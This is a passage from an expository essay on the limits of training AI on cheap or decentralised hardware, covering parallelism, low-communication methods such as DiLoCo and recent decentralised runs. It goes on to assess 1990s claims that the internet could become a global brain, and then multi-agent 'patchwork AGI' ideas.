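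A 120-billion-parameter model is still too large for Moravec's budget. Yuan and colleagues list server memory at $5 to $12 per gigabyte, so 1.5 terabytes costs $7,500 to $18,000, not including the H200. But they also tested an older gaming card, the RTX 3090, in a computer with 251 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The card has only 24 gigabytes of its own, yet it trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 341 tokens a second.

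At that speed, one pass through the mathematics examples would take about three days if each was 300 tokens long. Pretraining the same model on a trillion tokens would take 93 years, and 20 trillion would take almost 1,900. The card ran at about 30 trillion operations a second, roughly a fifth of its peak. Even at full peak, pretraining on 20 trillion tokens would take about 400 years.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that disks could one day let everyday computers train trillion-parameter models. Training one would need at least 12 terabytes of storage, which a few solid-state drives can provide. At 10 gigabytes a second, reading all that data and writing it back would take 40 minutes, and the computer would have to do this for every update. A developer might accept a few hundred updates to fine-tune a model, but pretraining can take hundreds of thousands.

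## What is lost when one computation is split between machines

The estimate that 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days assumed that adding chips causes no delays. In practice, some of the work has to happen in a fixed order, so extra machines can't speed it up. Machines that share a job also lose time sending each other data. Data centres use very fast links to keep this delay tolerable, but over home internet connections it can make thousands of computers slower than a single chip.

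### Work that has to happen in order

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest speed-up that extra machines can provide. Suppose one machine takes one unit of time to do a job, and several machines can divide a share p of the work between them. With n machines, that share takes p/n, but the rest still takes 1 − p. The job is therefore faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

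If machines can share 95% of a job, 1,000 of them finish it 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095) = 19.6 times as fast as one. A job that takes one machine 100 hours still takes 1,000 machines just over five, and 999 of them are idle for five of those hours.

| Share of the work that machines can divide | Speed-up with 10 machines | With 100 | With 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
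| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

A language model writes each token after the one before, so a thousand computers can write a thousand answers at once but can't write all the words of a single answer at the same time. Training is also sequential, because each update starts from the parameters the last one produced. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the model DeepSeek V3 took about 235,000 updates, each based on 63 million tokens. Many machines can split the tokens within one update, but none can start the next update until that one is finished.

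Developers partly get around Amdahl's law by using extra machines to do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. A company with ten times as many chips usually trains a larger model, which adds a lot of work that can be split between machines and little that can't. The law therefore limits the speed of a single job much more than the amount of work a network can do.

### Waiting for messages

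The formula leaves out the time machines spend communicating. Suppose each machine working on the 95% job adds messages that take 0.01% of the original running time. Ten machines are 6.8 times as fast as one, and a hundred are 14.4 times as fast, but a thousand are only 6.6 times as fast. Beyond about a hundred machines, each new one adds more delay than it saves.

In his replies to Hanson, Moravec explained that messages of this kind were why he got only 40 MIPS from the Connection Machine's 4,096 processors. The processors formed a grid, which suited calculations with the same regular layout. His program combined a robot's sensor readings into a map of its surroundings. The readings and the map were separate grids, and each time the program aligned them in a new way, the machine had to move data between processors. He tried about six versions of the program during a 1992 sabbatical at Thinking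 Machines, which built the computer. In the end he thought two ordinary workstations, at 20 MIPS each, would have been better, cheaper and more convenient.

He had more success with the workstations already on his network. Over some holidays he ran learning programs on a few dozen of them for weeks at a time. But he found the workstations impractical for routine robot control because their users complained when the machines slowed down. A robot also needs its next instruction within a fraction of a second, while a day's delay in finishing a learning program matters little.

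### What volunteers' computers can do

SETI@home was ideal for a loose network. From 1999 to 2020, the University of California, Berkeley, sent pieces of radio telescope recordings to volunteers, whose home computers searched them for signals from other civilisations. A typical piece covered 107 seconds of a narrow band of frequencies and was about a third of a megabyte. A dial-up modem could fetch it in about a minute, and the computer then worked on it for hours. No piece depended on any other, so if a volunteer switched off the computer, the university could send the same piece to somebody else.

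Folding@home used volunteers' computers in a similar way to simulate how proteins move. Epoch AI calls it the largest collaborative computing project so far. It peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers of the time combined.

A company called Intelligence Realm tried the same approach with Artificial Intelligence System, a volunteer project meant to simulate a human brain in real time and eventually produce a conscious machine. The company first tried to repeat Izhikevich's simulation of 10¹¹ neurons, in which 27 processors took 50 days to simulate one second. Izhikevich had estimated that nobody could simulate a brain in real time before 2016, and the company hoped to prove him wrong.

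Fifty days is 4.3 million seconds, so a real-time simulation would have needed about 117 million of his processors, even if they lost no time communicating. In January 2010 the project had 7,119 participants. If each had provided ten times the power of one of his processors, simulating one second of brain activity would still have taken almost half an hour.

The project also had to pass signals between neurons. If the volunteers' computers exchanged signals after every simulated millisecond, and each exchange took 50 milliseconds over the internet, they would wait at least 50 seconds for every second they simulated. The project ran on BOINC, a volunteer computing system that sends tasks to separate computers and collects the results. This works well for simulating neurons but badly for passing signals between them. By April 2009 the volunteers had simulated more than 700 billion neurons,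 several times as many as a human brain has. The project never came close to producing a conscious machine, and its website disappeared after November 2010.

### Ways of dividing up a neural network

Training a neural network is more like simulating a brain than searching for radio signals, because the chips have to update each other several times a second (Transformer, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*).

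Developers have to split up a large model even if they are in no hurry, because it doesn't fit on one chip. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes training a model with 535 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needed 8.6 terabytes of memory, not counting intermediate results. A B200, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip, has about 200 gigabytes, so the model needed at least 44 of them.

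In data parallelism, each machine, or group of chips acting as one, has a complete copy of the model and computes an update from different text. The machines then average their updates and apply the average to every copy before starting the next batch.

An update to a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it takes 0.4 seconds at 400 gigabits a second, a speed available in AI clusters. At 100 megabits a second, a reasonable speed for a home connection, it takes about 27 minutes. Sending 200,000 updates would take 22 hours in the cluster and ten years over the home connections.

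Epoch AI made a similar calculation for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. With a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each update would take eight days and the whole training run 5,000 years. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need only about 260 years if it had enough memory, because it would not have to send its updates to other machines.

Model parallelism divides a model between machines. One form splits every layer, so each machine calculates part of the layer's result, and the machines combine their parts before starting the next layer. A model with 80 layers therefore needs at least 80 exchanges to process one piece of text. Developers normally use this method only between chips with very fast links.

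Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a block of consecutive layers, as on an assembly line. The machines send on only the results from the last layer in each block, which is far less data than the parameters. But if eight machines process one batch, seven of them are idle at any moment. Splitting the batch into m smaller parts keeps more of them busy, and with s machines the idle share of the time is

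(s − 1) / (m + s − 1)

With eight machines and 32 parts, it is 18%.

Pipelines over slow connections work better with bigger models. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the machines send but quadruples the arithmetic they do, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis compressed this data up to a hundredfold and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines.

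A mixture-of-experts model can also be divided by putting different experts on different chips. Wojdyla's team used this method to train its 535-billion-parameter model. An earlier method had limited the team to a 360-billion-parameter model, which used about as many parameters for each token as the larger one. But dividing a model by expert requires sending every token to the chips that hold its experts. Each expert could process only a fixed number of tokens, and the system dropped 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts. The chips ran at 21.5% of their peak speed, partly because of communication, even though they had some of the fastest links available.

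A pipeline can also run a trained model on several cheap computers. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, enough to fill the memory of 88 RTX 5070 Ti cards. If the cards were in different homes and each handover between them took 20 milliseconds, a token would take almost two seconds and an answer of 20,000 tokens nearly ten hours. If the cards were in one room, the handovers would add less than a tenth of a second per token. Such a network could serve many users at once, but the cards alone would cost more than $100,000.

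### Exchanging updates less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind reduced the communication needed for data parallelism with a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ. Site m trains alone for H steps and ends with parameters θₘ. The sites then average θ − θₘ and use the result as if it were a single large gradient to update the shared model. They also carry over some of the direction of earlier updates, which gives much better results than simply averaging the parameters.

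If the sites in the 20-gigabyte example exchange updates every 500 steps, they need 400 exchanges instead of 200,000. At 27 minutes each, the exchanges take about a week instead of ten years.

Exchanging updates less often usually makes the model somewhat worse, because the copies on different machines drift apart between exchanges. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), researchers trained a small language model on two machines and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 34.1 when the machines exchanged updates after every step, 35.4 when they did so every 128 steps, and 36.4 every 512 steps. With four machines, though, exchanging updates every 128 steps produced a slightly better model than exchanging them after every step.

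The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculated from experiments by Charles and colleagues that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training computation. If the loss kept growing at the same rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites the same experiments as showing that DiLoCo improves with model size and can sometimes beat ordinary data parallelism. These findings are compatible, because adding sites may make DiLoCo worse even if it performs better than data parallelism at first.

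Sites can also send their updates in pieces while they keep training, and round the numbers in those updates to fewer bits. According to Epoch AI, a version of DiLoCo that does both needs a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because much of the work is generating attempts at a task, which each machine can do separately. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), from the company Prime Intellect, calls it "inherently more asynchronous". The machines can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to stop whenever its parameters change. More than 800 machines took part in the INTELLECT-2 run, which further trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating the attempts took four times as much computation as updating the model.

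### The largest runs so far

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter language model that Prime Intellect trained from scratch over the internet, using up to 14 servers at a time across three continents. The servers spent 83 to 96% of their time computing.

In *Covenant-72B* (March 2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported a much larger run, which they called the largest of its kind. The model has 72 billion parameters and learned from 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could join, but eight would cost more than $200,000 even at the 2025 price of the older H100.

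The participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each participant sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant kept the unsent changes and added them to later updates.

Open participation required a defence against cheating. A central program tested samples of the submitted updates to see whether they improved the model. It penalised any participant whose update helped more with other text than with their assigned text, since this suggested copying. It also scaled down unusually large updates so that no one participant could dominate the average.

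Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes and then paused for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of their time computing. They also report connection speeds of at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are inconsistent if each participant had one such connection. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload. Downloading the other 19 updates would take another ten minutes, reducing the time spent computing to about 60%. The speed limits may have applied separately to each participant's eight processors, which would bring the pause close to 70 seconds.

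The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on several tests of everyday reasoning. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind the best models of 2026, but matching it shows that slow links need not ruin a large model. Consilience, an earlier decentralised model, scored 24.2% on MMLU despite its 40 billion parameters, about what guessing would produce.

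*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a smaller model, with 12 billion parameters, over better connections. The training spanned four regions of the United States, joined by links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and ran more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

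| Run | Parameters | Machines | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers on three continents | 83 to 96% of time spent computing |
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | More than 800 | No comparable figure |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s | 94.5% of time spent computing |
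| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | Data centres in four US regions | More than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation |

Splitting a very large machine into loosely connected parts can even save time, because chips break. If each chip fails once a year, a machine with 1.2 million of them has a failure about every 26 seconds. In ordinary data parallelism, every failure interrupts all the chips. Douillard and colleagues simulated such a machine and found that it did useful work only 58% of the time, even when it could carry on with fewer chips after each failure. When they divided it into eight groups that trained independently between exchanges, it did useful work 88% of the time. In its announcement, Google compares the 88% with 27%, which is the result for a system that can't carry on with fewer chips.

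In real training experiments with simulated failures, the models were about as good as those trained in the ordinary way. Douillard and colleagues tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters, so quality could still suffer at the much larger sizes where failures matter most. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes another low-communication method for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

### How far decentralised training could go

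Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that slow connections would probably not prevent training at frontier scale. INTELLECT-1 had used only two of the available techniques, exchanging updates every 100 steps and rounding them to 8 bits. Epoch AI estimated that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large. Training it would take about 64 times as much computation, because larger models also need more text. Nobody has tested all these techniques together at that scale.

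Finding enough computers looked harder. The largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula, did not narrow the gap much. The computation used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

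Epoch AI doubted that decentralised training could keep growing as fast as it had, and used two existing networks to estimate how large it might become. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. A network that attracted as much investment in equipment as Bitcoin, about $30 billion, could do 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any known model had used. The Folding@home comparison may be too generous, because its volunteers' computers did not have to exchange updates. Bitcoin's miners joined to make money, so a training network of that size would probably have to pay its members well.

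Epoch AI thought decentralised training was unlikely to catch up with the frontier before 2030. Large companies have little reason to train models over the public internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres.

They do have a reason to connect those data centres, because it is hard to supply enough electricity in one place. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported in November that the largest clusters were outgrowing single sites, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on links between regions. Larger runs face obstacles other than distance. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, moving data would make a three-month run inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 40 times the computation used for Grok 4.

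Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run split across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build larger single sites first. Each of the dozen sites would use about 800 megawatts, enough to power more than a million gaming PCs.

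## The claim that intelligence would arise from the internet

Decentralised training uses a network to build an AI that somebody has planned. In the 1990s, several writers expected more from the internet than that. They made three claims that people often run together:

- The internet might become intelligent without anyone planning it.
- A network is the right design for a mind, so engineers should build one that way.
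- The internet offers data, computing power and paying customers that a lone machine lacks.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, the internet could supply everything needed to build an AI without becoming one itself.

### Could a network wake up?

In 1993 Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. One was that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might "wake up". The words in brackets matter because they make people part of the system. Vinge classed networks under "intelligence amplification", which means making people more capable. He thought this would be much easier than pure AI because human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems, so engineers would not have to solve them again.

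His example was Usenet, a collection of discussion groups older than the Web. He thought the computer systems of the time were so complex that they would have broken down if the people who ran them couldn't get help from its "group mind." Usenet made these people more capable, but people still did nearly all the thinking. By Moravec's estimate, a user's brain had five million times the computing power of a 20-MIPS workstation. We can therefore learn very little from the success of such a network about how much hardware a machine needs to think.

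Vinge later separated the two possibilities in a 2008 list, according to Gizmodo. In his "Internet scenario", humanity and its networks, computers and databases together become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In his "Digital Gaia" scenario, the network of small processors built into everyday objects does this without people. He thought either could happen by 2030, but only Digital Gaia would be a machine intelligence.

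The "global brain" also includes people. Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, defines it as the intelligent network formed by the planet's people and the technologies that connect them. The physicist Peter Russell, who coined the phrase in 1982, and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that the brain has 10 billion neurons and the world would soon have 10 billion people, so with fast enough communication humanity might jump to a higher level of organisation.

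Heylighen called this a "coarse analogy" and said the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons. Even the right number would not show that intelligence would arise from the internet, since a human liver has more than 100 billion cells and does not think. He also called it "wishful thinking" to assume that a global brain will appear if people just communicate more.

Heylighen thought conflicts of interest were a serious obstacle. Evolution has sometimes turned independent creatures into parts of a larger one, as when single cells formed the first animals. But this is rare, because some members benefit from the group's work without contributing, and the group needs a way to stop them. Humans are still torn between cooperation and selfishness, so he concluded that humanity is not yet a superorganism, an organism made of other organisms. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) compared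 society to a sponge, whose cells can survive alone. He mainly asked there how useful it is to treat society as an organism, which is a much more modest question than whether it has a mind.

Heylighen did propose a mechanism in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996), written with Johan Bollen, which describes a web that learns from its users. The web would strengthen a link whenever people followed it, much as connections between neurons grow stronger with use. If many readers went from a page about penguins to one about birds and then to one about flight, the web would eventually add a direct link from penguins to flight. Programs that explore these links would serve as its "thoughts".

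This proposal is more useful than counting people, because programmers can build and test it. But an intelligent web of this kind would be designed, so it would not show that networks become intelligent without anyone planning it. Learning which page a reader wants next is also only a small part of intelligence.

The science fiction writer Damien Broderick rejected the idea that size alone could be enough. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) wrote that the world's telephone network will never "wake up", even with billions of switches exchanging data at the speed of light, but he thought AI programs on very fast machines might.

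Broderick did not explain the difference at that point, but an obvious one is that an AI program already has instructions for learning or solving problems, so a faster machine lets it do more of that. A telephone exchange connects callers, and adding a billion switches only lets it connect more of them. The objection is weaker against the internet, whose computers can run any program, including an intelligent one. But somebody would still have to write or train that program, and it might then run just as well on one machine.

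The same book includes a forecast, based on Daniel Clemmensen's ideas, that people and the internet would reach a critical mass together, "maybe around 2006". The combined system would then start rewriting itself and improve enormously within weeks. The internet has grown far beyond its 2006 size, but nothing like this has happened.

### Intelligence is not consciousness

"Waking up" can mean becoming able to solve problems or becoming conscious. A system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, writing in Scientific American, treats the two as "quite different questions". An AI might do a scientist's job without feeling anything, and a mouse may feel pain even though it can't do arithmetic.

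In Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012), Koch said that it might already feel like something to be the internet. He multiplied several billion computers by hundreds of millions of transistors in each to get about 10¹⁸ transistors, a thousand times his figure for the synapses in a brain. But the total would be the same if the computers were disconnected, so we can't use it to judge whether the connected system has a mind. Koch agreed that the parts would have to be connected in the right way, and said he was not worried about the possibility.

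The philosopher Daniel Dennett told Slate that the internet could serve as the physical basis of a planetary mind, but that its architecture made consciousness "unlikely in the extreme". The connections in brains are organised for particular purposes, and he saw no reason why a network built for entirely different purposes would be organised the same way. The physicist Sean Carroll pointed out that natural selection shaped brains over millions of generations, and that nothing comparable was pushing the internet towards consciousness.

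Both men were talking about consciousness, but their objection applies at least as well to unplanned intelligence. A neural network becomes capable because training repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. Nothing adjusts the whole internet this way. Companies improve their own websites and programs, but a better shopping site does not make the internet as a whole better at reasoning.

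Whether machines can be conscious remains an open question. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, considers it possible that the most advanced AI systems will be as conscious as humans within five to thirty years, but also that they will only mimic consciousness. A machine that can do human work would fulfil the forecasts about cheap computers whether or not it is conscious.

### What would count as evidence?

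Kelly (2008), in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, tried to make the idea testable. He described four stages for the world's connected computers: a manufactured superorganism, then an autonomous, a smart and finally a conscious one. Signs of autonomy would include the network repairing itself, defending itself and controlling its own goals. He suspected that the network had some autonomy and was starting to become smart.

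His examples don't show that this happened without planning. Internet traffic regulates itself partly because computers send less when the network is congested, but engineers wrote the rules that make them do so. Google's software learned to correct spelling by observing people who could spell. This is machine learning, but Google designed the software and ran it on its own computers.

Kelly's strangest example came from a 2002 study of some 300 million packets, the small units in which computers send data. About 5% of the malformed packets had no known cause, and he suggested that such a packet might be a signal the network had created itself. An undiscovered bug is a much more likely explanation. An unexplained packet would be interesting only if it had some effect, such as helping the network respond to a new problem.

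To test for consciousness, Kelly suggested looking for a "map" the network keeps of itself. Researchers could disturb the map and see whether the rest of the network reacted. This would be a good test of whether the network uses a model of itself, but many engineered systems also use such models. A robot's navigation program contains a representation of the robot, and few people would call it conscious for that reason.

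A network would show good evidence of unplanned intelligence if it solved several new problems that no person or program in it was trying to solve. A single success could be luck. The ability should also disappear when researchers cut the connections but leave the computers running. Sending data around a broken cable would not count, because engineers designed the internet to do that.

Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, made one of the few attempts to measure anything relevant. They used a quantity called phi, which neuroscientists developed as a possible measure of consciousness. It is high when a system's parts do different things but also affect each other:

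Φ = Σₖ H(Mₖ at time 0 | Mₖ at time 1) − H(X at time 0 | X at time 1)

Here X is the whole system, each Mₖ is one of its parts, and H is the uncertainty that remains about an earlier state once you know a later one. The sum adds up this uncertainty for each part taken separately, and the last term is the uncertainty for the whole system. If the parts never affect each other, looking at the whole removes no extra uncertainty and phi is zero. A digital camera with a million light sensors has a phi of zero because each sensor responds only to its own patch of the scene.

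Engel and Malone first applied phi to 68 groups of four people. Groups with higher phi tended to do better on a range of tasks, with a correlation of 0.37, so phi accounted for about 14% of the variation in their performance. Groups of Wikipedia editors with higher phi also tended to produce better articles.

They then examined traffic on one major internet link in San Jose over six years, using one minute of data roughly every six months. At least 200,000 machines sent data in each sample, but phi is so hard to calculate that they could analyse only about 100 machines at a time. They recorded which machines sent anything in each tenth of a second. Phi rose over the period for three of the four methods they used to choose machines. The trend depends partly on a correction they made after new recording equipment caused a drop in the values.

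The result suggests that the machines' activity became more interdependent, but a video service sending data to more responsive customers might produce the same pattern. Engel and Malone had no measure of how well the internet as a whole performs at any task, so they could not test whether higher phi made it more capable. They note that the properties phi measures may be necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

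None of this evidence comes close to showing that a machine mind arose unplanned, and nobody appears to have found better evidence. The case for intelligence arising from the internet is stronger if people count as part of the system. Wikipedia had more than 3 million English articles by 2010, far more than any one person could write. Heylighen explains that each edit leaves a visible result that prompts others to correct or extend it, so contributors can work together without a central plan. But people wrote those articles, just as they wrote the books in older libraries, and Heylighen considered Wikipedia far from an active, autonomous global brain.

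### Is a network the right design for a mind?

The mathematician Ben Goertzel, who founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen, made a different argument in the late 1990s. He thought a mind is a large collection of varied processes that constantly exchange messages and change each other. A mainframe with simple terminals was a poor model for this, because only the central computer did any thinking and the terminals merely served as its senses. Separate personal computers barely communicated. A network of computers running programs that interact has the right structure, and he thought this would do half of an AI programmer's job.

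In his plan, a web page containing a small program would act roughly like a group of neurons, and a link between pages like a connection between groups. A new operating system would let programmers treat the network as a single community of processes, whatever kind of computer each process ran on. He thought intelligence might emerge from such a web within years rather than decades, but he did not think connecting the computers would be enough.

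Goertzel knew that one digital computer can run any program another can, as Turing had shown. But he claimed that a program works badly on hardware that doesn't suit it, and is harder to experiment with. He compared this to playing a punk song on a violin. A violinist can play every note, but won't think of the variations that would come to mind on a guitar.

This is a reasonable argument against a computer that does one thing at a time, but it doesn't show that a mind needs several computers. An ordinary PC can run hundreds of processes by switching between them, and today's teams of AI agents can share one machine. A single computer's hardware has also become far more parallel since Goertzel wrote.

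Processes that constantly exchange messages should be kept close together. Engel and Malone put the typical one-way delay on the internet at about a tenth of a second. If a thought requires a hundred messages, each depending on the one before, the delays add up to ten seconds. Two processes on the same computer can exchange data through its memory in about a ten-millionth of a second, so a hundred messages take a hundred-thousandth of a second. A mind of the kind Goertzel described would run much better on one machine than across the internet, or on a cluster if it were too large for one machine.

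He also gave a practical argument for networks. Suppose engineers in 1995 set out to build an AI machine from 100,000 of the best chips and needed three years to finish it. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, the finished machine would equal only 25,000 of the best chips of 1998 and about 6,500 of those of 2001. On the internet, people would keep replacing their own computers, so the combined system would never become obsolete all at once.

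Price-performance has improved more slowly since then, doubling every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that rate, 100,000 chips would lose about 55% to 70% of their relative value in three years, rather than 75%. This is still a large loss, but AI companies have accepted it because slow links cost them more.

### What the internet supplied

David Stork, founder of the Open Mind Initiative, made the most practical case for the internet in KurzweilAI's *Artificial Intelligence in the World Wide Web* (2001). He wanted machines that could recognise patterns, reason, plan and understand jokes as well as an average person. He said an unconscious "zombie" that behaved intelligently would be enough.

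He thought the internet resembled a brain more closely than a supercomputer did. Neither the brain nor the internet has a "master" region, and both keep working when some parts fail. Computers exchange messages in fairly simple formats, as neurons do. Webcams and microphones could serve as senses, and machines that opened doors or watered gardens could serve as muscles. By some estimates, the internet's total computing power already exceeded a human brain's.

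These similarities turned out to matter very little. A neural network also has no neuron that controls the others, wherever it runs, so developers could decentralise the software while keeping the hardware in one building.

Stork considered commercial demand more important than the resemblance. Hundreds of millions of people wanted help searching and summarising the Web, and he expected them to pay for it. Companies wanted programs that could find the best price or alert lawyers to important clauses in documents. He thought this demand was a much stronger incentive than space travel or humanoid robots. This was a good prediction, since search companies and online services became some of the largest investors in AI. But they spent much of the money on their own data centres rather than relying on their customers' computers.

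He also pointed to the computing power that internet users could share. By 2001, SETI@home's three million computers had done as much work as one PC could do in 60,000 years. A PC running at 500 million operations a second would do about 10²¹ operations in that time, a ten-thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

Yet Stork thought people overrated raw computing power. He wrote that supercomputers had the computing power of a fly's nervous system, but nobody could write software to see, fly and smell as a fly does. By Moravec's estimates, supercomputers were far more powerful than that, so software would have lagged even further behind hardware. Stork believed better software would require much more data, especially about common sense.

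He illustrated the problem with a sentence from the Web about "finding good places to eat with little ones". A computer might take this to mean eating the places, or using little ones as cutlery. People avoid such mistakes because they know countless facts that nobody bothers to teach them, like the fact that a mother is older than her biological son. The company Cycorp had spent nearly 350 person-years entering such facts by hand.

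The Open Mind Initiative asked ordinary internet users to do this work. They filled in blanks, described pictures and typed out handwritten words, and the system gave them the examples it could learn the most from. Stork hoped to turn some of the tasks into games, so that people would contribute hundreds of millions of hours without thinking of it as work.

Stork was right about the importance of data, but wrong about where most of it would come from. Developers later trained language models on trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet. The models picked up much common sense from ordinary writing, even though few people write down that mothers are older than their children. If 100 million volunteers had each written a hundred ten-word answers, the total would have been 100 billion words, less than a hundredth of a 20-trillion-token training set. Stork mentioned online encyclopedias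 that anyone could edit, but considered them less relevant because nobody used them to train AI. OpenAI later included Wikipedia in the training data for GPT-3.

Stork also underestimated how much computing power was needed. The text was useful only because developers could afford to process it, and the pooled computers of 2001 could not have done so, however much data they had. Sending one update for a 10-billion-parameter model over a 50-kilobit-per-second modem would have taken 37 days. Developers collected text from all over the internet, then trained their models on clusters.

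Once trained, a model can run without the cluster or the internet. A 2026 model running offline on a home PC can infer that the "little ones" in Stork's example are children.

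## Whether many cooperating agents do better than one

A home PC that can run one such model can also run several copies that work together. The modern form of the network claim is that high ability will come from organising many AI agents well rather than from building one better model. These agents can already search, write code and check each other's work, whereas in the global brain, people did nearly all the thinking.

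### Patchworks and societies

Tomašev and colleagues call their version "patchwork AGI". Today, the same model may solve a very hard scientific problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one, so a group of different agents might cover each other's gaps. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

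Nobody would have to design the whole patchwork. Agents could find each other through shared communication standards and buy skills they lack. A better program for distributing tasks might suddenly make the whole network more capable. Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork AGI by looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of task to count as general intelligence.

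The financial report is an illustration, not an experiment. One agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code editor could do all four jobs in turn, so the example does not show whether the extra ability would come from having several agents or several tools.

Evans and colleagues expect the next great rise in intelligence to come from societies of people and agents. They argue that earlier rises also had social causes, such as larger groups of primates, then language, then writing and institutions. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and merge the results. Each copy could do the same with its part.

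Their best experimental evidence concerns debates inside single reasoning models, not teams. These debates appeared even though training rewarded only correct answers. Experiments that amplified the debates linked them to the models' higher accuracy.

Marvin Minsky had proposed a similar idea in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He explained the mind as a large collection of simple parts without minds of their own, which he also called agents. These agents are all inside one person's head, so his theory is compatible with AGI running on one computer.

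### What a team gains and loses

Several agents can search at the same time, although by Amdahl's law the steps that must run in order limit how much time this saves. Agents can also specialise, with different instructions, tools or training. One agent can check another's answer without having read the reasoning that may have led to a mistake.

A team also has more working memory. A model's working memory is its context, the text it is processing, and models tend to become less reliable as the context gets longer. If ten agents each read a tenth of a set of documents, they may miss less than a single agent that reads the whole set.

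But agents lose information when they pass work on, because a summary leaves things out. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has read and worked out, and M the messages that a team's members receive instead. If the messages contain only material from C, then

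I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C gives about Y. An ideal single agent can always do at least as well as the team, because it could write the same messages to itself and answer from those. The argument fails if team members bring in new information, for example by running searches that the single agent did not run. It also says little about a real model that overlooks half of a long context.

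Teams can waste effort in other ways. Two agents may do the same work without knowing it. An agent that receives a wrong figure may pass on a wrong result even if its own calculation is correct. Messages also take computing power to write and read, and the number of pairs of agents that could exchange them grows quickly, from 45 among ten agents to 4,950 among a hundred.

### Ten attempts at the same problem

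In the simplest kind of team, the agents don't communicate at all. If each of k agents has a probability q of solving a problem, and their attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. So ten agents that each fail four times out of five will usually produce at least one correct answer.

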